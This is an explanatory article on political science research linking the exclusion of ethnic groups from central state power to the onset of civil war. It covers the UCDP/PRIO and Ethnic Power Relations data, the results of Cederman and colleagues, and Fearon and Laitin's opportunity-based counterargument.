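# Political exclusion of ethnic groups and the onset of civil war

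## What counts as exclusion from state power and as the onset of civil war

An ethnic group is politically excluded when none of its representatives holds a share of central executive power, such as the presidency, an influential ministry, or a senior post in the administration or the army. Statistical studies covering most of the world since 1946 find that rebellions start more often in the name of excluded groups than of groups with a share of government. Political scientists disagree about why. Some argue that exclusion itself causes rebellion because people resent being ruled by others. Others emphasize opportunity and expect rebellion wherever a weak state, money, terrain or foreign help makes fighting feasible. Still others argue that causation runs the other way, because rulers exclude the groups they already fear.

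Any test of the link between ethnic exclusion and civil war needs data on wars, ethnic groups and who held office each year. These data depend on the definitions researchers choose, and a few of those choices change the results.

### Civil war and its onset

A civil war is an armed conflict between a government and an organised opponent inside the same state. Most of the studies take their wars from a list kept jointly by the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) at Uppsala University in Sweden and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). UCDP defines an armed conflict as fighting between a government and a named organisation, over who governs or over territory, that causes at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. Civilians killed in crossfire or in the bombing of a town count towards the 25. UCDP calls a conflict a war when it reaches 1,000 deaths in a year.

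Pettersson (2026), in *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook*, sets out the rules for the current list of conflicts, which covers 1946 to 2025. The threshold of 25 deaths applies to each pair of opponents, so a government that fights two rebel groups, with 20 deaths in each fight, has no conflict on the list that year. It also applies to each calendar year, so 30 deaths between June and September count as a conflict, but 30 between November and February may not, because they can be split across two years. A single attack can meet the threshold, as the Omagh bombing in Northern Ireland did in 1998.

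Onset is the first year in which a conflict meets the threshold, which can be years after the fighting starts. In Ethiopia's war over Eritrea, the first battle deaths came in September 1961. Ethiopia abolished Eritrea's autonomy in 1962, but annual battle deaths did not reach 25 until three years after the first deaths. Dating the war by the threshold therefore makes the loss of power appear to precede the war, although the killing began first. Researchers must also decide how long a lull has to last before renewed fighting counts as a new onset. UCDP opens a new episode after a single year of inactivity.

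Many "civil wars" in this literature are small because the threshold for counting them is low. *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* (Cederman, Wimmer and Min 2010), which introduced the main data on exclusion, counted conflicts from 25 deaths, and only half of them ever reached 1,000 deaths in a year.

The definition of civil war excludes much political killing. It leaves out riots, pogroms, fighting between communities or militias in which no government takes part (which UCDP classes as non-state conflict), and the deliberate killing of civilians (which it classes as one-sided violence). Uppsala University put deaths from one-sided violence in 2025 at about 76,500, the most since 1994, and deaths from non-state conflict at about 14,500. Onset is a poor guide to how badly a group fares because it measures armed resistance, so a government's massacre of an excluded group that never fights back adds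 nothing to the count of civil wars.

Other scholars define civil war differently. Sambanis (2004), in *What Is Civil War?*, found no consensus on how to measure it and warned that estimates of its causes vary widely as a result. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl later compiled their own list of civil wars for 1945 to 2016 and used it to rerun several studies based on the UCDP/PRIO list. They found that several important results depended heavily on the coding. A finding that holds on two or three lists therefore deserves more trust than one that holds on only one.

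### Counting groups without counting power

Before anyone had worldwide data on which groups held office, researchers used demography. Their usual measure was an index of ethnolinguistic fractionalisation: the probability that two people drawn at random from a country belong to different groups. If $p_i$ is the population share of group $i$, the index is

$$1-\sum_i p_i^2.$$

The shares came from a 1964 Soviet atlas, the *Atlas Narodov Mira*, whose compilers grouped people mainly by language. Economists used the index first, to study corruption and growth. In the early 2000s, civil war researchers, including the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin, began using it to test whether ethnic grievances cause war.

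In a country of two groups with 80 and 20 per cent of the population, the fractionalisation index is 1 − (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.32. It is the same whether the majority rules alone, the minority rules alone, or the two share a cabinet. Researchers who find no link between the index and war therefore learn something about diversity but almost nothing about exclusion. Polarisation indices, which some scholars preferred, have the same defect because they too are calculated only from population shares. Cederman and his co-authors add that many of the groups listed by anthropologists and linguists play no part in politics.

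The political scientist Ted Robert Gurr came much closer with the Minorities at Risk project, which he began in 1986. His team recorded how states treated particular groups, year by year in the later data, and whether those groups protested or took up arms. But the project included only groups that faced systematic discrimination or had mobilised politically, so it covered hardly any groups in power. It had five "advantaged" minorities and some groups that shared power while also protesting or rebelling, but no ruling majorities. Researchers could therefore compare groups that faced more or less discrimination, but they could not reliably compare excluded groups with groups in power.

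Cederman and colleagues point out other problems with the design. In Chad, Afghanistan and Liberia, a group could go from victim of discrimination to ruling elite within a few years, and a list of minorities "at risk" is poorly suited to recording such changes. It also has no natural place for a majority under minority rule. Studies using these data conflicted on the basic relationship between discrimination and rebellion. Some found that political discrimination raises the risk of rebellion, one found no clear relationship among religious minorities, and Gurr's own study of the 1980s linked discrimination to less rebellion. These conflicts are partly due to differences in research design and probably also to the sample.

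In *Introducing the AMAR (All Minorities at Risk) Data*, Birnir, Laitin and colleagues (2018) showed how much Gurr's list of 288 groups left out by comparing it with 1,202 groups that societies themselves recognise as ethnic, whatever their politics. They argue that the data that replaced Gurr's may also favour groups prone to fight, because they too list politically active groups.

### The Ethnic Power Relations data

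Researchers at ETH Zurich and the University of California, Los Angeles, built the Ethnic Power Relations (EPR) data to record who governs. EPR defines ethnicity as a felt sense of commonality based on a belief in shared ancestry and culture, with language, faith or physical appearance as possible markers. It includes a group as politically relevant if at least one organisation claims to represent it in national politics, or if the state discriminates politically against its members. The second criterion requires the state to target the group's political rights; poor schooling or bias in hiring is not enough.

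The original rules leave out clans and tribes that define themselves by genealogy. Marquardt (2021), in *Measuring politically-relevant identity, with and without groups*, uses Somalia to show that a country with widespread exclusion can appear to have none if clan decides who gets a share of power but the coders do not count clans as ethnic. The Varieties of Democracy project avoids this problem by asking experts how far social identity governs access to power in a country, without listing any groups. Its ratings correlate strongly with EPR and show broadly similar trends, though the ratings capture finer changes within a country and EPR may allow more reliable comparisons between countries. Marquardt proposes statistical models that combine the two.

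Nearly a hundred country experts judged how much power the leaders of each listed group held. They answered an online survey, and workshops then settled the final codes. For each country, the coders split the years from 1946 to 2005 into periods and gave each group one status per period. They looked only at executive power, meaning the presidency, the cabinet and senior posts in the administration and the army. They gave the most weight to whichever of these mattered most, such as the army in a military dictatorship. They ignored routine reshuffles, and they left out parliaments to limit the work.

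The resulting scale has eight rungs.

| Rung | What the group's leaders hold | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | All executive power | Included |
| Dominance | Nearly all of it, with a few token members of other groups | Included |
| Senior partner | The larger role in a power-sharing government | Included |
| Junior partner | A lesser role in a power-sharing government | Included |
| Regional autonomy | No central power, but influence over a province or district | Excluded |
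| Separatist autonomy | A territory that they have declared independent | Excluded |
| Powerless | No national or regional power, without targeted discrimination | Excluded |
| Discriminated | No national or regional power, because the state deliberately keeps the group out | Excluded |

Three features of the scale are easy to misread. Power sharing can be informal, so a cabinet that includes members of different ethnic groups counts even if no law or treaty requires it. The scale measures absolute influence, not influence relative to population, so a group with half the population and two minor ministries is a junior partner and counts as included. A group that runs its own province but has no influence in the central government counts as excluded, although most people would not use the word that way.

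Separatist autonomy is the awkward category, because the groups' leaders have usually withdrawn from the central state themselves. Every group in the category also fights at some point, so a high rate of conflict is close to true by definition. When Cederman's team dropped these cases as a check, their other results stayed the same.

Later releases changed the scale. *Integrating Data on Ethnicity, Geography and Conflict* (Vogt, Bormann and colleagues 2015) describes the 2014 release, in which separatist autonomy became "self-exclusion" and regional autonomy became a separate yes-or-no entry beside national status. The old scale could not show that a group had both regional autonomy and national power, as Iraq's Kurds did after 2005, when they had a regional government in the north and the presidency in Baghdad. Included groups had regional autonomy in 2,180 of their 10,600 yearly observations.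 Groups with power only in their region are now labelled "powerless", so that label covers more groups in recent studies than in the 2010 study.

The 2014 release of the Ethnic Power Relations (EPR) data lists 819 groups between 1946 and 2013, while Vogt and colleagues count 342 in Minorities at Risk. It also includes smaller countries than the original release did. The 2019 release extends the data to 2017. The newest release dates from 2023, and PRIO documents a tool for loading it in *Reads the EPR Core 2023 data*.

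### Linking a rebellion to a group

EPR's coders link ethnic groups to wars by looking at what each armed organisation wanted and whom it recruited. A conflict counts as ethnic only if the organisation openly pursued ethnic aims, such as self-determination, language rights or a larger share of government for its group, and drew its fighters and allies mainly along ethnic lines. The coders then assign the conflict to the group in whose name the organisation fought. Where several organisations fought for different groups, as in Burma, Chad and Angola, the coders split the war into fronts. This turns 124 ethnic conflicts between 1946 and 2005 into 146 group-level onsets. If a group's status changed in the year a war broke out, the coders use its status from before the fighting.

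The link between an ethnic group and a war records in whose name people fought, but not how many members of the group approved. An organisation can also rebel while other leaders of the same group sit in government. The United Liberation Front of Assam, in north-eastern India, did this, so its war appears in the data as a rebellion by an included group. The 2014 release is somewhat better because it links each group to one or more named rebel organisations.

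### The United States, coded by hand

The United States is a useful example because most readers know its history and can judge the coding for themselves. The 2019 release lists whites, Latinos, African Americans, Asian Americans, American Indians and Arab Americans. For 1946 to 1965, African Americans count as politically relevant on two grounds, because the NAACP represented them in national politics and because southern states kept most of them from voting. The coders judged Latinos, Asian Americans and Arab Americans politically irrelevant in this period, so they did not rate these groups' access to power. They coded whites as having a monopoly, since whites held the presidency and every cabinet seat. They coded African Americans as discriminated, the lowest category, and American Indians as powerless, a rating many historians would consider too mild.

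The codes change in 1966, the year after the Voting Rights Act and the year Robert Weaver became the first Black cabinet member. Whites move from "monopoly" to "dominance". African Americans move up to "powerless", and Latinos and Asian Americans enter the same category. These codes hold until 2008, but the one for African Americans is debatable from 2001 onwards, because Colin Powell and then Condoleezza Rice ran the State Department. "Powerless" is defensible only if one believes that neither held the post as a representative of African Americans, or that their presence was token. Another expert could reasonably have chosen "junior partner".

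In the table that a statistician works with, each group in each year is one row, called a group-year. African Americans supply 20 rows as discriminated and then 43 as powerless. Every one has a zero in the column for onset, because no organisation fighting the government in their name caused 25 battle deaths in a year. The fractionalisation index, worked out from the population shares in the same release, is about 0.49 before 1966 and about 0.49 after. (Those shares are themselves rough. The release has whites at 69 per cent of the population as far back as 1946, when the true figure was nearer nine in ten.)

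### Reading an odds ratio

With the data for every country pooled, most studies use an odds ratio to compare how often onsets occur in the group-years of excluded and included groups. The odds of an onset are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. The odds ratio divides the odds for excluded groups by the odds for included groups, so 1 means no difference and 3 means the odds are three times as high for excluded groups. Because an onset occurs in only about one group-year in two hundred, odds and probability are almost equal, and a ratio of 3 means that excluded groups face roughly three times the yearly risk, though that risk is still small.

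Many tables give the natural logarithm of the odds ratio rather than the ratio itself. In the main model of the 2010 study, the coefficient for exclusion is 1.21, so the odds ratio is *e* raised to the power 1.21, or about 3.4. The model leaves out groups with a monopoly or dominance, since a group that is the government cannot rebel against it. The ratio therefore compares excluded groups with partners in power-sharing governments, holding constant the model's other factors, such as national income and group size.

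## The view that exclusion drives groups to rebel

The argument that exclusion itself causes rebellion starts from what people expect of a modern state. Emperors and kings could rule subjects who shared neither their language nor their faith, because they claimed power by descent or by the grace of God. Nationalism replaced these claims with the principle that rulers and ruled should belong to the same nation. People who accept that principle expect a government to look after its own nation, so they see a government run by another ethnic group as foreign rule.

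Andreas Wimmer, a sociologist who helped build the EPR data, traced how this expectation affects everyday politics. Officials win support by steering jobs and public money towards their own group. Voters prefer parties led by members of their own group, defendants hope for a judge from it, and citizens prefer police from it. A share of central government therefore gives a group's ordinary members better access to jobs and services, a better chance of a fair trial, some protection from arbitrary violence, and the status of a people who own the state. In the 2010 study that introduced the data, Cederman and colleagues describe the desire for such a share as at once material, political and symbolic. On this account, exclusion denies people both dignity and government salaries, so there is little point in asking which of the two a rebel wants.

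"Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?" combines Wimmer's argument with a model from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who divided a country's politics into members, who have privileged access to government, and challengers, who do not. If ethnic groups fill both roles, rebellion in a group's name should be more likely the less power its leaders hold, and a recent loss of power should raise the risk further. Large groups should rebel more than small ones, and groups that have fought before should be more likely to fight again.

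### From comparison to rebellion

*Inequality, Grievances, and Civil War* (Cederman, Gleditsch and Buhaug, 2013) gives the fullest account of how exclusion from office can lead to grievance (a shared belief that the state treats the group unjustly) and then to war. In this account, members of an excluded group compare their position with that of other groups, judge the difference unjust, blame the state for it and mobilise. The process can stop at any of these steps.

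Before exclusion can drive people to rebel, they must think of themselves as members of an ethnic group, which they do more in some periods than in others, and compare their group's position with that of the group in power. The comparison produces a sense of injustice if they judge that the other group has no right to its position. The political scientist Roger Petersen, who studied ethnic violence in twentieth-century Eastern Europe, uses the word "resentment" for the emotion that follows. He thinks it grows as people repeatedly see evidence in daily life that another group ranks above them.

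Disadvantaged people must also blame the state, or the group that controls it, for their grievance to become political. If a region is poor because its soil is bad, for example, the people who live there may blame bad luck instead.

Mobilisation is the hardest link to explain because of the free-rider problem. If a rebellion succeeds, every member of the group benefits, including those who stayed at home, so each has a reason to let others take the risk. Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch (2011), in *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War*, think scholars have exaggerated this problem. Staying at home is often no safer than fighting, since armies and rebels both kill civilians and rebels may punish those who refuse to help. In laboratory experiments, people will spend their own money to punish free riders. Organisers can also recruit through an ethnic group's networks of kin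 and neighbours, and anger at an injustice is itself a powerful recruiting tool. The three therefore treat grievance as one of the resources that make rebellion possible, which makes their view harder to distinguish from the view that opportunity decides whether groups rebel.

Even then there may be no war. A government can offer redress, although most rulers are reluctant to share power or let a region secede, and an angry group without money or organisation can do little against a well-armed state.

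The 2013 book traces the path from inequality through grievance to civil war in a number of cases, but nobody has measured grievance directly for the whole world over the period since 1946. Its third chapter, *From Horizontal Inequality to Civil War via Grievances*, therefore takes an indirect approach, identifying inequalities between groups that ought to produce grievances and checking whether wars follow. The worldwide statistics test whether inequality and war go together, and the role of grievance in connecting them remains an interpretation.

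### How often groups on each rung rebel

In the main test, a 2010 study, Cederman and colleagues sorted 29,519 group-years from 1946 to 2005 by the group's access to power. In those group-years, 146 rebellions began.

| Rung | Group-years | Onsets | Onsets per 100 group-years | Odds ratio against senior partners, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 1,672 | none possible | – | – |
| Dominance | 1,709 | none possible | – | – |
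| Senior partner | 2,884 | 9 | 0.31 | 1 |
| Junior partner | 5,357 | 18 | 0.34 | 1.4 |
| Regional autonomy | 5,433 | 13 | 0.24 | 2.3 |
| Powerless | 7,482 | 45 | 0.60 | 3.3 |
| Discriminated | 4,506 | 42 | 0.93 | 5.3 |
| Separatist autonomy | 476 | 19 | 3.99 | 26 |

In the simplest comparison, rebellions began in 119 of the 17,897 group-years of excluded groups, or 0.66 per cent, and in 27 of the 11,622 group-years of included groups, or 0.23 per cent. The rate for excluded groups is about 2.9 times as high, and a gap that large would almost never arise by chance if exclusion made no difference.

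That ratio of 2.9 overstates the support for the theory. The included groups contain those with a monopoly or dominance, which cannot rebel against their own government but add 3,381 group-years to the denominator of the rebellion rate. Without them, the remaining included groups had 27 onsets in 8,241 group-years, a rate of 0.33 per cent, and the ratio drops to 2. It is also imprecise, because it rests on so few rebellions by partners in government. If every onset were independent, a 95 per cent interval would run from about 1.3 to 3.1, but onsets in the same country are surely not independent.

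Including groups with separatist autonomy also inflates the ratio, since such groups fight almost by definition. Without them, there are 100 onsets in 17,421 group-years, or 0.57 per cent, and the ratio is about 1.75. The raw figures therefore support a real difference between excluded groups and partners in government, but a smaller one than the headline ratio implies.

At a yearly risk of 0.66 per cent, about 72 per cent of excluded groups would go 50 years without a rebellion in their name (0.9934 to the power of 50), and about 28 per cent would see at least one. The same calculation gives about 15 per cent for partners in government and about 37 per cent for discriminated groups. These figures assume that every group in a category runs the same risk every year. Some groups rebel repeatedly, so the share that ever rebels should be somewhat lower.

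Groups with regional autonomy do not fit the prediction that risk falls as power grows. They have no share of central government, yet they rebelled in 0.24 per cent of their group-years, less often than junior partners, who do have a share. The difference rests on 13 onsets against 18, so it could easily be chance. How much exclusion appears to matter also depends a good deal on whether groups with regional autonomy count as excluded. If they were counted as having a share of power, the remaining excluded groups (powerless and discriminated) would have a rate of 0.73 per cent, 2.5 times the 0.29 per cent for all other groups able to rebel.

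### What the regression adds

Groups on different rungs differ in other ways too, such as their size and the wealth of their country. To hold some of these constant, Cederman and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which treats the logarithm of the odds of an onset as a sum of separate contributions:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=b_0+1.21\,E+1.64\,D+0.29\,\ln S+0.85\,C+\dots$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a rebellion begins in the group's name in a given year. $E$ is 1 for an excluded group and 0 for a partner in government, and $D$ is 1 if the group lost status in the previous two years. $S$ is the group's share of the population of all politically relevant groups in the country, and $C$ is the number of earlier conflicts fought in its name since 1946. The remaining terms cover national income, national population and the time since the group last fought. The sample omits ruling groups and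 years of continuing war, and contains 24,445 group-years.

All four coefficients are significant at the 1 per cent level. The odds ratio for exclusion is about 3.4, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 5.7, calculated from the published standard error.

The regression's 3.4 is close to the raw 2.9 partly by coincidence. The raw figure includes ruling groups and the regression does not, so the 3.4 should be compared with the raw ratio of 2, which leaves them out. The controls raise that ratio, most likely because partners in coalition governments tend to be larger groups in poorer countries, and both traits go with more rebellion, so they look more peaceful when compared with excluded groups of the same size in equally wealthy countries. A good part of the estimate therefore depends on the controls being the right ones. The case for including national income is the strongest,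 and in the model excluded groups run about three times the risk of included ones at every income level.

The controls also reverse the raw order of junior partners and groups with regional autonomy. In the last column of the table above, groups with regional autonomy have 2.3 times the odds of senior partners, and junior partners have only 1.4 times. The authors conclude that risk rises along a continuum as power falls. This fairly describes the column as a whole, but neither 2.3 nor 1.4 differs reliably from 1. When they compared excluded groups only with one another, powerless groups did not differ reliably from groups with regional autonomy, while discriminated groups had more than twice the odds. The evidence for a high risk at the bottom of the scale is much firmer than the evidence for a gradient in the middle.

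Cederman and colleagues then reran the model in several ways. The odds ratios below show how much the main results moved.

| Version of the model | Exclusion | Recent loss of status | Doubling of group size | Each earlier conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 3.4 | 5.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Allowing for differences between world regions | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Comparing only within countries | 3.8 | 4.9 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
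| Counting only wars of 1,000 deaths or more | 4.0 | 6.5 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

The comparison within countries is the most demanding of these checks. It gives each country its own baseline risk, so permanent features of a country, such as its mountains or its colonial past, cannot explain why its excluded groups rebel more than its included ones. The estimate for exclusion hardly changes, which is good evidence against the idea that exclusion is merely a sign of a badly run country. However, countries with no ethnic conflict drop out, leaving 15,734 group-years. The method also does not control for differences between groups in the same country, for instance if the rulers have excluded the group they expect to fight them.

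With the higher threshold, which leaves 76 onsets, the effect of exclusion is if anything slightly larger, so the finding does not depend on counting small insurgencies as civil wars. The results also held after controlling for the Cold War, the decade and the type of regime. Democracies were no less prone to ethnic conflict than autocracies. Among excluded groups, the main findings held both for rebels who wanted to secede and for those who wanted to take over the government.

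Group size has a modest effect. A group with 10 per cent of the population has nearly twice the odds of rebelling of a group with 1 per cent. Cederman and colleagues offer two explanations: large groups have more recruits and money, and excluding a larger part of the population is more scandalous. Only the second concerns grievance, and the effect of group size is consistent with both. An earlier test by Buhaug, Cederman and Rød, *Disaggregating Ethno-Nationalist Civil Wars* (2008), is also ambiguous. They paired each excluded group with the group at the centre and found that excluding powerful minorities raised the likelihood of conflict considerably, but so did rough terrain in the group's home region and distance from the capital.

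The effect of past conflict holds up least well in the robustness checks. In the main model, each earlier conflict multiplies the odds of another by 2.4. Cederman and colleagues explain this by the habits war leaves behind. Nationalists tell flattering stories about old battles, families hand down memories of atrocities, and former fighters have comrades and organisations they can revive. But the effect nearly disappears in the comparison within countries, which they attribute to a lack of variation among the countries that had conflicts. It is also possible that past conflict mostly identifies countries where fighting is common for other reasons, and so would add little once each country has its own baseline.

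### Losing power

A recent loss of status has the largest effect of the four. Groups that had moved down the scale in the previous two years had about 5.2 times the odds of rebelling that other groups had, with an interval of roughly 2.4 to 11. The result changed little when Cederman and colleagues looked back one year or five instead of two.

The theory behind the prediction comes from the sociology of emotions. People mind losing what they had more than never having had it, and if they can blame someone for the loss, they become angry enough to fight to get it back. Leaders who have just lost office can draw on that anger. Any fall in the group's access to power counts as a loss, including expulsion from the cabinet, the abolition of a province's self-government, or a move from being ignored to being actively barred.

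The model adds its terms on a logarithmic scale, so their odds ratios multiply. A group whose partners have just expelled it from government is both excluded and downgraded, so its odds are about 3.4 × 5.2, or 17 times, those of a partner whose position is secure. If a secure partner's yearly risk is about a third of 1 per cent, a newly expelled group's risk is over 5 per cent a year, at least while the shock is recent. The model assumes that the two effects multiply in this way, and the authors note that their estimates for downgraded groups become imprecise when the groups are large.

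Advocates of the grievance view count the effect of downgrading among their best evidence. Exclusion can last for generations, so it doesn't easily explain why a group rebels in one decade and not the next. A fall in status happens at a particular time, so it can help explain when a group rebels. It also ought to weaken the group, which loses ministries, budgets and influential allies, so if rebellion depended only on opportunity, one might expect the group to be less likely to fight.

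That last inference can be challenged. Politicians and officers who have just lost their posts may still have soldiers who obey them, money, and detailed knowledge of the state's weak points, none of which a group long out of power can match. Resentment and the means to act on it may both be near their peak in the first years after a group loses power.

The few cases that Cederman and colleagues examined individually do not settle whether exclusion drives groups to rebel. Among the 17 rebellions by partners in government that did not aim at secession, only two came within two years of a loss of status. One was in Togo, where President Eyadéma had long favoured his own Kabré group in the army and the administration. Under pressure to democratise, he accepted power sharing in 1991, and later that year he and his entourage in the army launched a coup. The other was the 1984 coup attempt in Cameroon,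 after power passed from Ahmadou Ahidjo's Fulani-dominated regime to Paul Biya, a Beti. Both events fit the statistical prediction, but the people who acted were soldiers and insiders defending privileges rather than an aggrieved people rising against domination. A third case fits the theory but falls outside the two-year window. The Sara dominated Chad from independence in 1960 until 1978, and Cederman and colleagues trace a Sara rebellion in 1991 to long frustration at losing that position.

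### Countries instead of groups

Wimmer, Cederman and Min (2009) also studied exclusion at the level of whole countries, using the same EPR data to ask which states, among all those independent since 1945, see ethnic wars. They found that more diverse countries were no more prone to conflict. The risk depended on how the groups in a country divided power, and three arrangements raised it, each in a different way.

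States that excluded a large part of their population on ethnic grounds faced more rebellions. The fractionalisation index cannot show this pattern because it does not measure who governs. States where many competing elites shared power had more fighting among those elites. Secessionist wars were more common in incohesive states, where the central government had ruled its territory directly for only a short time.

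They used a multinomial regression, which estimates the chances of several outcomes at once, to test whether the three arrangements led to different kinds of war. The possible outcomes were rebellion, infighting, secession or none of these, and each arrangement predicted a different kind of conflict. In their estimates, ethnic politics predicted civil war as strongly as a country's level of economic development, then the best-established predictor.

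Only the finding about large excluded populations directly concerns the claim that exclusion leads groups to rebel. The finding about infighting complicates that claim, because including every group in government creates more partners who can come into conflict. All three findings support the theory's broader idea that ethnic groups go to war over control of the state, not because of ethnic differences themselves.

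In *Square Pegs in Round Holes*, Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch (2014) returned to country-level data to explain why earlier researchers had found no effect of grievance. They built national indices of political discrimination and of differences in wealth between ethnic groups. These predicted the onset of civil war much better than the fractionalisation index or the usual measure of income inequality, even when the model included other factors related to grievance and opportunity. They concluded that the earlier researchers had tested the wrong kind of inequality.

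### Rich groups and poor groups

The usual measure of income inequality is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 if everyone has the same income to 1 if one person has it all. It doesn't reflect which people are rich. Two countries can have exactly the same incomes, but in one every ethnic group has its share of rich and poor, while in the other one group has all the rich and another all the poor. Their Gini coefficients are the same, though on the grievance theory only the second country's inequality makes rebellion more likely. The development economist Frances Stewart calls inequality between individuals vertical and inequality between culturally defined groups horizontal. In the 2013 book, the chapter *Economic Inequality and Civil War* argues that earlier studies failed to link inequality with war because they relied on measures of vertical inequality.

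Horizontal inequality is hard to measure worldwide, because household surveys cover few countries and often do not record ethnicity. In their 2011 study, Cederman and colleagues instead used the economist William Nordhaus's estimates of 1990 economic output for each cell of a global grid, with cells measuring one degree of latitude by one of longitude. They laid the settlement areas of EPR's groups over the grid, added up the output inside each area and divided it by the area's population. By this measure, the Slovenes and Croats in Yugoslavia were rich and the Albanians of Kosovo were among the poorest, as one would expect. In Myanmar the estimates hardly vary, despite considerable gaps between centre and periphery, because the underlying data are unreliable. Such errors probably make the effect of inequality look smaller than it is.

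Their main measure of a group's economic distance from the rest of its country is

$$\left[\ln\left(\frac{g}{G}\right)\right]^2,$$

where $g$ is output per head in the group and $G$ is the average for all groups in the country. A group at the average scores zero. Because of the square, a group with half the average scores the same as a group with double, about 0.48.

Since the grid describes 1990, they studied 1991 to 2005, when only 52 conflicts began across 6,438 group-years. Groups far from the average in either direction fought more often. For their preferred estimate they dropped groups of fewer than half a million people, for whom the grid is too coarse, which left 42 onsets in 3,967 group-years. The coefficient rose from 0.67 to 1.75. The reason for dropping small groups is sound, but an estimate that changes this much when ten onsets are dropped should not be treated as precise.

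Political exclusion and economic inequality each kept their effect when both were in the model. An excluded group had about 3.2 times the odds of conflict of an included one. A group with half or double the average income had about 2.3 times the odds of a group at the average. The two effects neither cancelled nor amplified each other. This counts against the argument that ethnic conflicts are really economic conflicts, because political exclusion should then have stopped mattering once income was in the model.

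Rebellion by rich groups is harder to explain than rebellion by poor ones, because rich groups have more to lose. The study's explanation, which comes from the political scientist Donald Horowitz, is that people in advanced regions often believe they pay more into the treasury than they get back and subsidize the rest of the country. Slovenia and Croatia, which left Yugoslavia in 1991, are the standard examples. Oil does not explain the pattern, since excluding oil income from the figures increased the estimated effect for rich groups.

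The evidence is firmer for poor groups than for rich ones. When Cederman and colleagues estimated the relationship without assuming its shape, risk rose on both sides of the average, but the increase was clearly distinguishable from zero only for poorer groups. Removing the most extreme cases, such as the Ijaw in Nigeria and the Chechens in Russia, weakened the effect of inequality but did not eliminate it. Inequality predicted wars over territory but not wars over who governs, perhaps because a measure built from maps suits groups with a homeland. Hillesund, Bahgat and colleagues reviewed research on inequality between groups and also found solid support for the claim that economic and political inequality makes conflict more likely among the relatively deprived, but they did not draw the same conclusion about the privileged.

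One check on the link between exclusion and conflict used the status of groups in 1992 to predict which of them would see a conflict begin by 2005. The effect of inequality grew stronger, but the effect of exclusion weakened and was no longer statistically significant. The researchers expected this, because a single snapshot misses any power that groups gained or lost after 1992. The test covers only 286 groups, so it is weak evidence either way.

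### Testing the belief in the middle

All these studies infer a sense of injustice from an unequal distribution of offices or wealth. Sakstrup and Bartusevičius (2024), in *Group-Based Injustice, but Not Group-Based Economic Inequality, Predicts Political Violence*, examined injustice and inequality separately in 18 African countries. They found that injustice towards a group predicted political violence but economic inequality between groups did not.

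This partly supports the chain that Cederman, Gleditsch and Buhaug describe, because they hold that inequality leads to violence only when people judge it unjust. It also casts doubt on their method. If perceived injustice can predict violence when economic inequality does not, a map of wealth is a poor measure of what people resent. Political exclusion may be a better one, since it is visible and the government is plainly responsible for it, but the EPR data cannot show whether members of an excluded group felt wronged, because they record who held office.

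## The view that opportunity decides where rebellions start

Many groups resent their governments but few rebel, so even a perfect measure of how wronged each group feels might not predict wars. In the 2010 study, fewer than one excluded group in a hundred rebelled in a typical year. Scholars who emphasise opportunity conclude that the explanation must be the chance to fight a government and survive, which is rarer than resentment.

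### Why a few hundred fighters are enough

Fearon and Laitin made the most influential version of this argument in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003). They point out that most civil wars since 1945 have been insurgencies, in which small, lightly armed bands fight from rural bases. There are often only a few hundred or a few thousand active rebels, even in wars that kill thousands of civilians. A government that knew who the rebels were and how to find them could destroy them fairly easily, so they have to hide.

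Rebels can stay hidden only if the people around them don't inform on them. Both sympathy and fear help keep people quiet. Rebels who know a village well enough to learn who talked can threaten to punish informers, and ethnic rebels often do this to members of their own group. A long war in a group's name is therefore weak evidence that most of the group supports it.

The average level of grievance in a group might matter little, as some rough arithmetic shows. If one person in 500 is angry enough to fight, a group of a million people has 2,000 potential guerrillas. If the government treated the group far better and the share fell to one in 2,000, there would still be 500. Fearon and Laitin think that 500 to 2,000 active guerrillas can sustain a long and destructive war under the right conditions. On this account, almost every sizeable group has enough angry people for a rebellion, and groups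 differ in whether the police can find them and whether young men have better alternatives to fighting.

The rarity of war is not a strong argument against grievance, though, because it also counts against opportunity. Poverty and mountains are common too, and most poor, mountainous countries are at peace in most years. A common condition can still multiply the risk of a rare event, as smoking does for lung cancer, although most smokers never get the disease. The argument from rarity shows that grievance alone predicts war poorly, but data are needed to determine whether grievance raises the risk.

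### Poor countries and weak states

Fearon and Laitin studied 161 countries from 1945 to 1999. They counted 127 civil wars, each with at least 1,000 deaths in total, an average of at least 100 a year and at least 100 on each side. Their main model leaves out 13 anticolonial wars. It estimates the chance that a war begins in a country in a given year, so it compares countries rather than ethnic groups.

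National income had one of the strongest effects. A country with $1,000 less income per head, in 1985 dollars, had 41 per cent greater annual odds of a new war. The estimates below give the chance that a war begins within ten years in an otherwise typical country.

| Characteristic | Low value | High value |
|---|---|---|
| Income per head | $573: 18% | $9,505: 1% |
| Population | 1.4 million: 6.4% | 56.3 million: 16.4% |
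| Mountainous land | None: 6.5% | About half: 13.2% |

Three other conditions that Fearon and Laitin associate with weak government also raised the risk. The odds of war were about five times as high in a state's first two years of independence as in later years. They were 67 per cent higher if the system of government had changed sharply in the previous three years, and 68 per cent higher under regimes that mixed democratic and autocratic features than under full autocracies.

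Ethnic diversity had no clear effect on the onset of civil war. Diverse countries have more civil wars, but they are also poorer, and the relationship disappears once the model includes income. Countries that were quite diverse but fairly rich had about a 5 per cent chance of a new war within five years, compared with about 15 per cent for homogeneous but poor countries. The estimate for ethnic diversity barely changed when the analysis was restricted to ethnic wars in countries with at least one sizeable minority.

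Fearon and Laitin also tested several sources of grievance. They recorded whether a state denied official recognition to a language spoken by at least 5 per cent of its people, and whether it favoured one religion or harassed another. Neither kind of discrimination was associated with more wars, and discrimination against regional languages was associated with slightly fewer. Democracy, civil liberties and income inequality had no reliable association with war either. The data on inequality were poor, and Fearon and Laitin claim only that they found no powerful relationship.

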